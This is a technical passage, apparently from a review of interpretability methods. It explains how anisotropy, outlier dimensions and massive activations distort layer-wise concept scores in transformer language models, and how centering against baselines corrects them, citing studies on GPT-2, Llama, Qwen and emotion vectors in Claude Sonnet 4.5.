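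Even a small difference between the positive and negative texts along the mean activation μ can add a large offset to the score. Suppose μ has length 100 and lies midway between the averages of the two sets. The positive average is 1 unit further along μ than the negative average, and the two also differ by 10 units at right angles to μ. The difference vector then has length √(1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05, and its cosine with μ is about 0.1. When this vector is rescaled to length 1 and used to score the texts, the offset is about 10, roughly as large as the gap between the two sets. The positive texts average about 15 and the negative texts about 5, so reading a positive average score as "concept present" would find the concept in both sets.

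A 1 percent difference along the shared direction can easily come from something other than the concept, possibly word frequency. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have much shorter embeddings than rare ones. If the positive texts use rarer words, their activations may differ in length from the start, although later layers could change this.

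### The offset's own layer profile

Both the length of μ and its angle to the concept vector change from layer to layer, so the offset changes too. It can also change sign. In the example just given, suppose that at some later layer the positive texts lie 1 unit less far along the mean direction than the negative ones, with everything else the same. The offset is then −10, so the positive texts average −5 and the negative texts −15. The average raw score of the positive texts has fallen from 15 to −5, which looks as if the model had dropped the concept or reversed it, even though the gap between the sets is still 10.

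Norm growth can't produce such a reversal, because it multiplies a score by a positive factor. That can exaggerate a profile but can't change the score's sign. When the raw score of a neutral text crosses zero, the first thing to check is the angle between v and μ.

With one fixed vector v for all layers, each layer changes the offset by the projection of its average output onto v. Patrawala and colleagues compared the outputs of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens and found an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. In these families, each layer partly undoes what the previous one did, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. A score on a fixed vector may therefore rise at one layer and drop back at the next. But the shared average doesn't fully explain these reversals. Patrawala and colleagues also compared them with outputs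 drawn independently from each layer's actual distribution, which preserves the averages, and a typical reversal was still about three standard deviations from the value expected from these draws. So a zigzag in a profile may well be specific to the text, and it could remain after the offset is removed.

### How anisotropy changes with depth

Ethayarajh found that the average cosine generally rises with depth in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent model. In GPT-2 it stays near 0.6 through layer 8 and then rises steeply. BERT's last layer is an exception, as it is much less anisotropic than the layer before it.

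Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the measurement on Wikipedia text, with 500,000 random token pairs per model. They added RoBERTa, which is a retrained version of BERT, and XLNet, which learns to predict words in varying orders. The table gives the two most anisotropic layers of each 12-layer model. The last column is the square root of the average cosine, which estimates the length of the mean activation relative to the length of a typical activation.

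| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Relative length of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.640 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 0.94 |
| BERT | 10 | 0.396 | 0.63 |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 7 | 0.705 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 0.86 |
| XLNet | 10 | 0.887 | 0.94 |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 0.99 |

In most of these layers, the mean makes up the bulk of a typical activation. The growth with depth isn't uniform, though. RoBERTa's two highest values are five layers apart, so its profile must dip between them. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports that anisotropy rises at every layer of BERT, whereas both other measurements show a drop at the end. Its sample was only 1,000 words, although Ethayarajh's was no larger. The sharp rise at GPT-2's last layer may partly come from software that applies the final normalization there, since its learned gains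 can enlarge some coordinates and shrink others.

Timkey and van Schijndel also trace nearly all of this anisotropy to a handful of outlier dimensions.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found a different pattern in larger models. In encoders such as BERT, which process text in both directions, anisotropy was fairly even across layers. In decoders, which process text from left to right and predict the next token, it followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked in the middle layers. The decoders included GPT-2, Llama 2, Falcon-7B and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters.

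The bell-shaped curve and Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2 is most anisotropic at the end can both be true, because they measure different things. The curve shows how uneven the variance is after centering, which removes the offset. A decoder could have its most uneven variance in the middle layers and its largest offset in the last ones.

The curve's bell shape may come from the extremely long activations at the first position, which in GPT-2 XL also occur mainly in the middle of the model. If one token in a thousand has an activation 100 times as long as the rest, it contributes about 100²/1,000 = 10 times as much to the total variance as all the others together. A single direction would then hold about 90 percent of the variance, even if ordinary tokens were spread evenly across directions. It would be better to recompute the curve without the first token before applying it to concept scores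 at ordinary positions.

The average cosines in the table come from 12-layer models released in 2018 and 2019. They show how large the effect can get, but they are poor estimates for a current model with several times as many layers. Measuring the average cosine over a few thousand tokens in the model under study gives a better estimate.

### What causes it

Researchers disagree about why activations share a direction. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, attribute it to how training treats rare words. To predict the next word, a model takes the dot product of its last activation with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. Training pulls the correct word's embedding toward the activation and pushes all the others away. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so its embedding is nearly always pushed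 away. The pushes are much the same for different rare words, so their embeddings end up in the same region.

Gao and colleagues analyze the extreme case of a word that never occurs in the training text. They prove that its embedding drifts without limit if some direction has a negative dot product with every last-layer activation, because moving the embedding along that direction keeps lowering the loss. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the activations, the smallest convex region that contains them all, does not contain the origin. They argue that normalization makes such a direction very likely in practice. Many models use the same matrix to embed input words and to predict output words, so the drift also affects the embeddings at the start of the residual stream.

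Interventions during training support the rare-word account. When Gao and colleagues penalized the cosines between embeddings, the cone of embeddings widened and a language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by 2.0 points on a standard test. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that freezing the embeddings of rare tokens is enough to reduce the problem for all tokens. But both results concern embeddings, whereas a concept score uses activations from the middle of the model. The proof also assumes that the last-layer activations all lie on one side of some plane through the origin. It explains how such activations push the embeddings of rare words together, but not why the activations lie on one side.

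*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested the rare-word account on models that read characters or bytes, which have no large vocabulary of rare tokens. All of them were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predict characters or bytes seemed even more so. Speech models had an average cosine of at least 0.2 at every layer. Most convolutional image networks, which have no attention, were nearly isotropic. These results are strong evidence that rare words aren't the only cause of anisotropy.

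Godey and colleagues explain the shared direction by arguing that sharp attention requires large dot products. An attention head computes a query vector for each token and a key vector for each token it might attend to, and the dot product of the two determines how strongly it attends. A head can focus sharply on a few tokens only if their dot products are much larger than the rest. Godey and colleagues took a block with BERT's initial random weights and added the same vector to all its inputs. The longer that vector was, the sharper the attention became, and the outputs always had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. Across checkpoints from a BERT model's training, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line as attention sharpened, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones.

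The inference from there to the residual stream is less certain, because training can shift a head's average query without changing its average input, μ. The average query is W_Q μ + b_Q, and training can change both the weights W_Q and the bias b_Q. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, acknowledges that the experiments on untrained blocks leave out training dynamics.

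Godey and colleagues also tested whether anisotropy always comes from a shared drift, by correlating the average cosine with the length of the mean across the layers of each model. They found no significant correlation for GPT-2 and several character and speech models. They take this as a sign that something besides drift contributes to anisotropy in some models. But the length of the mean is the wrong quantity to correlate, because it grows with depth as the activations do, and the average cosine depends on its size relative to theirs. A equals the squared length of the average activation after each activation is scaled to unit length, so a clearly positive A always means that the scaled activations share a direction.

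Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that EleutherAI's larger Pythia models are close to isotropic. This refutes the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic, and Godey and colleagues had already measured another exception, the image transformer MiT. The weaker claim, that attention encourages a shared direction but training may or may not produce one, could still be true. Razzhigaev and colleagues do show anisotropy rising during the training of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but they measured variance around the mean, so the mean itself could still be close to zero. That would be convenient for concept scores, because the activations would scatter unevenly but add little offset.

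Bernas and colleagues' explanation also involves word frequency. They followed token embeddings across training checkpoints in Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT models. In Pythia and SmolLM2, which are decoders, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved around less than those of rare ones (a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and the average distance from a token's own center). The pattern was weak or absent in EuroBERT, an encoder, with correlations of −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. They argue that this pattern keeps the curved parts of the space from influencing training, which then strengthens the locally flat directions. In support, they find that training updates concentrate in a few directions derived from activations, far more than in an equal number of control directions. That would explain why a few directions come to hold most of the variance, but activations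 can vary mostly along a few directions and still have a mean of zero.

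## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Extreme values in the residual stream come in two forms, outlier dimensions and massive activations. The activations of one text at one layer can be arranged in a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. An outlier dimension is a column with unusually large or variable values at many tokens. A massive activation is a single cell with an extreme value, often in the first row.

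Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. They also looked for outlier dimensions in Llama 2, which an older criterion defines as dimensions with a magnitude above 6 in more than 25 percent of layers and at more than 6 percent of tokens, on over 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 25 in the 13-billion-parameter model, none of which held a massive activation.

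An outlier dimension can shift the concept score of nearly every token, while a massive activation affects only a few tokens per text, but by a very large amount.

### One coordinate can dominate the cosine

The cosine between two activations is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(h, h′) = Σᵢ hᵢh′ᵢ / (|h| |h′|)

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine similarity over the random token pairs they used to measure anisotropy. These averages add up to the average cosine, so dividing each one by that total gives the coordinate's share. With 768 coordinates, an equal share would be 0.13 percent.

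They then removed the coordinates with the largest shares, recomputed the cosine of every pair, and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. The squared correlation, r², is the proportion of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain.

| Model and layer | Largest share of the average cosine | r² without the top coordinate | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
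| XLNet, 11 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| BERT, 11 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| GPT-2, 11 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| Word2Vec | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

At layer 11 of BERT, all but one of the 768 coordinates together explain less than 5 percent of the variation in cosines. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, has no single coordinate that dominates cosines this way. Without their top five coordinates, all four transformers had an average cosine of at most 0.25 at every layer.

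In XLNet's last layer, for example, outlier coordinate 667 averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to about 455. If coordinate 667 were always 180, the average cosine would be about 0.99. The measured value is 0.88, so the coordinate must vary a good deal between tokens.

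These outlier dimensions often take distinctive values at the first token and at periods, so they may be the same thing as massive activations. In GPT-2, however, the first token can't fully explain them. The inputs were 128 tokens long, so only about 1.6 percent of random pairs include a first token. No single term of a cosine can exceed 1, so first tokens can add at most 0.016 to a coordinate's average term. The top coordinate at layer 11 contributes 0.275 × 0.640 ≈ 0.18, so it must be large at other tokens too.

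The same coordinate can be both an outlier dimension and the site of a massive activation. In GPT-2 small, coordinate 447 has a massive activation of about 3,000 at the first position, and the multilayer perceptron that creates it also raises that coordinate at later positions, though far less. The two phenomena may therefore not be as cleanly separated in other models as they are in Llama 2.

### A large constant and a large variance

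The GPT-2 rows in the table show why an outlier's mean and variance need separate treatment. At layer 11, removing the coordinate with the largest share hardly changes which pairs are similar (r² = 0.967), so that coordinate mostly adds the same amount to every cosine. Removing two more lowers r² to 0.352, so at least one of them varies enough to reorder the pairs.

At the late layer of the three-coordinate example, the third coordinate has a large mean and a large variance, and the concept vector gives it a weight of 0.6. The table below changes one property at a time. The concept adds 4 to the score in every row.

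| Third coordinate | Offset | Standard deviation of the score | Chance that a concept text outscores a neutral one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 50, standard deviation 5 | 30 | 5.0 | 71% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 20 | 0 | 12.6 | 59% |
| Mean 50, standard deviation 20 | 30 | 12.6 | 59% |

The mean affects only the offset, so subtracting the average activation would make the last two rows identical, but it wouldn't raise either to 71 percent.

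### Whether predictions depend on the outliers

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested how much the models use these coordinates. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted token distribution changed, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions. Removing an outlier dimension often changed them more than removing an ordinary coordinate did, but by far less than its share of the cosine would suggest. This mismatch was smaller in BERT.

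A similarity measure at these layers can therefore depend mostly on coordinates that hardly affect the output. But the test has limits. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a coordinate by setting its layer-norm gain and bias to zero. In a pre-norm model such as GPT-2, this removes the coordinate from the normalized copy but leaves it in the residual stream, where it still counts toward the standard deviation that divides all the other coordinates. The test also does not cover earlier layers, where removing an extreme value can be disastrous.

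### Four values in Llama 2

In Llama 2 7B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, massive activations occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them at the first token, whatever that token is, and at the first period or newline, so a text has at most four. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 (standard deviation 141) and the second largest averaged −1,507 (standard deviation 83). The median coordinate magnitude in the same vectors was about 0.2.

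Massive activations occur at different tokens in different models. In Llama 2 13B, they occur only at the first token, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. In Mixtral 8x7B, they also occur at delimiters and at words with little content, such as "and" and "of".

Massive activations vary so little that they work like bias terms, constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. To test this, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. Setting them to zero in Llama 2 7B made its perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their averages changed almost nothing, and accuracy fell by 0.01 points. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect.

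The model therefore depends on these values but not on their variation. This is consistent with the results for GPT-2 and XLNet, because a constant set in an early layer can matter to every later layer and be nearly useless by the last one. Most models also cancel their massive activations shortly before the end of the network.

### How they appear and vanish

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the extreme values into the residual stream. The middle blocks change those coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values stay almost constant. Near the end, one or more blocks add values of the same size and opposite sign. The table converts the paper's block numbers into layer numbers.

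| Model | Layers | Appear at layer | Canceled at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, looked for the layer of origin in ten models and also found layer 7 for Qwen3 8B and layer 4 for Qwen2.5 7B. It was layer 2 in Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In Qwen3 4B, the layer stayed the same across tasks and input lengths from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was layer 6 for the base model and layer 7 for the instruction-tuned version.

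The perceptron usually creates the spike. In Llama's design, it computes two projections of its normalized input n, passes one of them through a smooth function, multiplies the two together and projects the result back into the stream. For tokens that develop massive activations, the smooth function changes its input very little, so each output coordinate is roughly quadratic in n. In the extreme coordinates a single unit direction s accounts for nearly all of the output:

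output in coordinate k ≈ λₖ (s·n)²

Doubling the overlap between n and s quadruples the output. A model's extreme coordinates share nearly the same s and differ only in λₖ, so they become large together in fixed proportions. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger in one LLaMA model to coordinate 894 of this input.

The first token triggers the spike because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own activation, and in the early layers this function turns the activation toward s. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98 percent of vocabulary tokens developed massive activations when placed first. Periods and newlines also develop them because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

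Massive activations stay roughly the same size through the middle layers because the residual stream carries them forward. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) removed the residual connections and found that massive activations still emerged in early layers but largely failed to reach later ones.

Shi and colleagues report that massive activations reappear at the first token in the model's last two layers, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that these layers cancel them. Both could be describing the same event, since a block that cancels a value of several thousand must produce an equally large output.

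### A step in the layer profile

A layer profile that includes the affected tokens inherits this pattern. Suppose you average the score over all tokens of a 100-token text in Llama 2 7B and use a random unit vector, which represents no concept at all. The two massive values give the first token a length of about

√(2,557² + 1,507²) ≈ 2,970

and a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions typically picks up 1/64 of an activation's length, so the first token scores about 46 in one direction or the other. An ordinary token scores about 0.3, if its coordinates are roughly normal with the median magnitude of 0.2 (which also puts its length near 19).

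The 46 points raise or lower the average over 100 tokens by 0.46. This shift appears at layer 2, persists through the middle of the model and disappears at layer 31. On a plot, it looks as if the model computed a concept early, kept it through the middle layers and removed it just before the prediction. Whether the shift is up or down depends only on the signs of the vector's weights on coordinates 1415 and 2533. The shift is twice as large if the text contains a period or newline.

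The step also shrinks as texts get longer, because the same 46 points are averaged over more tokens, so two sets of texts that differ only in length would have different profiles. Scoring only ordinary tokens avoids this, but a researcher who scores the last token of each prompt should check whether it is the first period or newline in that prompt.

### Two routes into a score

An extreme value can affect a score because the concept vector has weight on its coordinate, or because the value lengthens the activation.

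The first route is the one that produced the step. The score is a sum of products vₖhₖ, so even a small weight on an extreme coordinate can outweigh everything else. A random vector has small weights on such coordinates by chance, but a difference of means can have much larger ones. Suppose the positive texts have 20 tokens each and the negative texts 25, with no periods or newlines, and a researcher averages over all tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the first token then contributes

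2,557/20 − 2,557/25 ≈ 25.6

to coordinate 1415 of the concept vector, and about −15.1 to coordinate 2533. Together these two entries have a length of about 30, which is more than the length of an entire ordinary activation. The resulting vector would mostly distinguish short texts from long ones, whatever concept the texts were meant to illustrate. This is arithmetic on published averages and not a measurement of any real concept vector, but it is easy to check for by looking at a vector's largest entries.

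Punctuation can cause the same problem in sets of equal length. If each positive prompt ends with its first period and the negative prompts end with question marks, the difference of means at the last token includes the full 2,557.

Outlier dimensions also affect concept scores in this way. Their values are less extreme than massive activations, but they occur at nearly every token, so leaving out the first token doesn't help. If an outlier dimension's average differs slightly between the two sets of texts, the concept vector has a nonzero weight on that dimension, and that weight multiplies the dimension's large mean and variance.

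The second route affects scores that are divided by the activation's length, such as cosine similarity, but not raw scores. If the concept vector has no weight on coordinate k, then hₖ doesn't enter the dot product. In the formula s = |v| |h| cos θ, a larger hₖ increases |h| and decreases cos θ by the same factor. With the ideal concept vector (1, 0, 0), the concept text in the three-coordinate example has a raw score of 1 at the early layer and 5 at the late one. Its cosine with the vector falls from 0.71 to 0.10 because the third coordinate makes the late activation so long.

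Dividing by a layer's average vector length can also make the scores of ordinary tokens change suddenly between layers. In a 100-token text in Llama 2 7B, a first token of length 2,970 and 99 ordinary tokens of length 19 have an average length of about 49. Ordinary tokens' scores would be divided by 49 instead of 19 in layers with massive activations, so they would drop by more than half at layer 2 and recover at layer 31. The median length stays at 19, so it is a better divisor.

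Cosine similarity divides by the activation's length, so an outlier dimension affects each token's score. In XLNet's last layer, an activation with 180 in coordinate 667 is about 8.5 times as long as it would be without that coordinate, which makes its cosine with any concept carried by the other coordinates about 8.5 times smaller.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention from many heads, regardless of its meaning. The first token is usually one, and sinks tend to be the tokens that carry massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, and attention concentrates on those tokens from layer 3 on. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the largest jump in massive activations comes two layers before the largest jump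 in sink attention in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in a Llama model.

Normalization explains how massive activations could lead to attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, if the gains are 1, RMSNorm scales the first token's activation from length 2,970 down to 64, which turns its two massive values into about 55 and −32 and a typical coordinate of 0.2 into 0.004. Hardly anything specific to the text remains. The attention heads therefore receive nearly the same input from every token with these massive values, and they can learn to attend to these tokens when nothing else in the text is relevant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink then contributes nearly the same vector to every other token, so it acts as a constant added to the attention output.

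The order of events doesn't prove that attention sinks need massive activations. To test whether they do, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens, changing one feature at a time. They measured the prevalence of sinks with a sink ratio.

| Change | Largest value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard pre-norm) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
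| Block outputs also normalized | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Gate on each attention head, computed from the current activation | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 on | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

The second and third rows have strong sinks but much smaller extreme values, and the last row has the largest values but few sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks and extreme values occur together because of the pre-norm design, which lets large values accumulate in the residual stream and then turns them into nearly constant inputs. Neither is necessary for good predictions, since perplexity hardly differs between the rows.

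Normalizing block outputs doesn't always prevent massive activations. Gemma 2 normalizes them, in an arrangement called Peri-LN, but its 2-billion-parameter version still develops a value of around 3,000 at the first token. This value is in coordinate 334, where the learned gains after the normalization typically multiply the output by about six. The value grows gradually over the layers, so it would add a slope to a layer profile instead of a step.

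A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so the head can contribute little without attending to a sink. The gate has to depend on the current activation, because learned gates with fixed values left massive activations of about 1,900 and a sink ratio of 41 percent. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also finds that gating removes massive activations but largely preserves the sinks, which conflicts with the 6.4 percent sink ratio in the table. The disagreement matters little for concept scores, because the massive activations distort the scores and both papers find that gating removes these activations.

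Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier reached a similar result with a different method. They gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value that belong to no token, so the model had an explicit place for the constant. This model performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually with depth.

Researchers disagree about what massive activations contribute in standard models. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that attention sinks and massive activations both keep attention from mixing tokens too much. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, and massive activations limit mixing between ordinary tokens and the sink. Shi and colleagues think the fixed direction of the first token makes attention too rigid. In a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, they suppressed some of the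 first token's coordinates, which they chose using the coordinates' learned gains. Scores rose on most benchmarks, but often by less than a point, which is weak evidence that the rigidity does much harm.

The size of massive activations also depends on training choices that have little to do with what a model represents. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 1,848. Training without weight decay raised it to 12,275 and slightly worsened perplexity. If a researcher compared raw scores between two such models and included the first token, differences like these could easily exceed any difference in the concept.

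### Why some coordinates are special at all

In outlier dimensions and massive activations, a few coordinates hold nearly all of the extreme value, so the rotation argument from the first section does not hold without exception. If it did, training would have no reason to prefer one coordinate over another, and a strong feature would spread over all of them, with about 1/√d of its length in each.

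Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, searched for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model whose activations have 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded a magnitude of 6 somewhere in the test data. They also measured kurtosis, which indicates how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features point in random directions, an activation's coordinates should be roughly normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis was far higher at most layers, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

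LayerNorm was the first suspected cause of outlier dimensions, because it subtracts the mean over coordinates and has a separate gain for each one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that subtracts nothing and has a single gain for all coordinates, so rotating the activations doesn't affect how they are normalized. The model performed equally well, and the tails of its activation distribution were as heavy as before or heavier.

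Numerical precision was another possible explanation. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large features in separate coordinates might help. But rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks, so that the two used different coordinates. It learned as well as the original. The heavy tails appeared in the blocks' coordinates, and the kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3.

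The remaining possible cause is Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. Adam scales each weight's update according to the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its behavior depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah consider Adam the likely cause but did not train a model with a different optimizer to confirm it.

The rotated model also shows that the problem can exist without extreme coordinates. A rotation preserves all lengths and dot products, so rotating the concept vector along with the activations leaves every concept score unchanged, including the part that comes from the extreme values. A search for unusual coordinates would find nothing in such a model, even though one direction in the stream could still have a huge mean or variance.

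## Centering: subtracting a baseline activation

Centering subtracts a baseline activation b from every activation at a layer before scoring it:

v·(h − b) = v·h − v·b

The usual baseline is the layer's average activation μ. The subtracted term is then exactly the mean offset v·μ, so the average score over the texts that went into μ is zero at every layer. In the three-coordinate example, the scores become:

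| Layer and text | Raw score | Offset | Centered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, neutral | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Early, with concept | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Late, neutral | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Late, with concept | 34 | 30 | 4 |

The concept text's late-layer score is about 24 times its early-layer score before centering and 5 times after. Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove norm growth, so norm growth may account for some of the remaining factor of 5.

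Centering subtracts the same number from every text's score at a layer, so it doesn't change the gap between two texts' scores, the ranking of the texts or the spread of their scores. It therefore doesn't help a study that only compares texts at one layer.

The baseline also has to come from enough text. At the example's late layer, scores have a standard deviation of 12.6, so an average over 100 independent activations would typically differ from the true offset by about 1.3, a third of what the concept adds. With 10,000 activations, the error falls to about 0.13. Activations from the same text tend to be similar, so real samples need to be larger. The error differs from layer to layer, so a small sample can add false peaks and dips to the layer profile.

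### Centering the vector and centering the activation

Researchers also use "centering" for a different operation, subtracting an average from the concept vector. Both versions go back to work on word vectors. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the vectors from methods such as word2vec all share a component whose length is between a sixth and a half of the vectors' average length. After they subtracted it, much of the remaining variation lay in a few directions. They removed those too, about one for every 100 dimensions.

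Agreement with human ratings of word similarity rose by 1.7 points on average, although it fell by 2.6 points in one of 14 comparisons. Performance on word analogies, which rely on differences between word vectors, improved by only 0.4 points. Mu and Viswanath suggest that the subtraction had already canceled part of what the vectors shared. *All-but-the-Top* centered both vectors in each comparison. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applied the same procedure to representations from transformer layers.

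Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, adapted the first step to steering. They describe each activation in a set of texts as

h = αf + b + noise

where f is the direction for whatever the texts have in common, α is its strength and b is an offset that all activations share. Averaging over the texts removes most of the noise and leaves αf + b. Subtracting the average over a sample of training data then removes b.

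Centering can change a concept vector substantially. Jorgensen and colleagues built vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL and listed the tokens that each vector promotes most. Without centering, all three genres had the same top five tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centering, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", the science fiction list included "interstellar" and the sports list included "victorious".

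Centering raised the average accuracy of steering on six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, from 29.2 to 45.7 percent at layer 15 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It didn't help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers didn't seem to predict where it helped.

Steering only requires a vector without μ, because the researcher adds that vector to the activation. A score also depends on the activation, which still contains μ. Centering only the vector, like using a difference of means, therefore leaves a mean offset in the score unless the vector is orthogonal to μ.

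### The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used both of Mu and Viswanath's steps, in modified form, to build vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The construction has four steps:

1. The model wrote short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics per emotion, or 205,200 stories in total.
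2. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations at each layer over all tokens from the 50th on, since the emotion should be apparent by then.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.
4. They computed the principal components of activations on emotionally neutral transcripts. These are the directions along which the neutral activations vary most. They kept enough of the top components to explain 50 percent of the variance and projected them out of every emotion vector.

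In symbols, with mₑ for the average of one emotion, m̄ for the average over emotions, and the kept components as the columns of U,

vₑ = (I − UUᵀ)(mₑ − m̄)

Sofroniew and colleagues added the fourth step because the vectors also seemed to respond to things unrelated to emotion. It reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in the scores, but they say their qualitative findings also hold without it.

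None of these steps changes the activation h, so a raw score vₑ·h can still contain an offset. In part of their analysis, they subtract the average score over more than 6,000 transcripts and divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average score has the same effect as subtracting the mean activation μ of those transcripts from h, because the average of vₑ·h is vₑ·μ.

### Choosing a baseline

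The baseline determines what a score of zero means.

| Baseline | A positive score means |
|---|---|
| Layer average over a broad corpus | More of the concept than in the corpus on average |
| Average at the same token position | More than other texts have at that position |
| Average over related concepts | More of this concept than of the related ones |
| Matched neutral prompt | More than in nearly the same text without the concept |

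A broad corpus is the natural default for a layer profile, but the kind of text in it can change the profile's shape. Replacing a baseline b₁ with b₂ adds v·(b₁ − b₂) to every score at that layer, and this amount can change with depth. Two centered profiles of the same concept in the same model can therefore have different shapes if one baseline is averaged over encyclopedia articles and the other over chat logs.

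Subtracting a separate average for each token position helps when some positions differ systematically, as the first does. In Llama 2 7B, this would remove the average massive activations at the first token but not their variation between texts. That token's score on a random unit vector would still typically be about 2.6 in magnitude, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary token, so it is safer to leave it out. Position averages also don't handle the first period or newline well, because its position varies between texts.

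Subtracting an average over related concepts makes the score more specific. All 171 emotion averages contain whatever is typical of emotional stories in general, and subtracting their mean, m̄, removes it. The centered score can help distinguish joy from pride, but it is a poor measure of whether a text is emotional.

The emotion vectors also sum to zero, as deviations from an average always do. Unless the vectors are rescaled, the 171 scores of any text also sum to zero, however many emotions the text expresses. When the "joy" score rises from one layer to the next, the other scores must together fall by the same amount.

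Subtracting a neutral baseline from emotion activations leaves in the part that all emotions share. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average activation for neutral text from the average for each emotion and scales the result to length 1. In SmolLM2-1.7B, which has 24 layers, the average cosine between emotion vectors was 0.960 at layer 6, 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24. The paper takes this as evidence that the middle layer separates emotions best.

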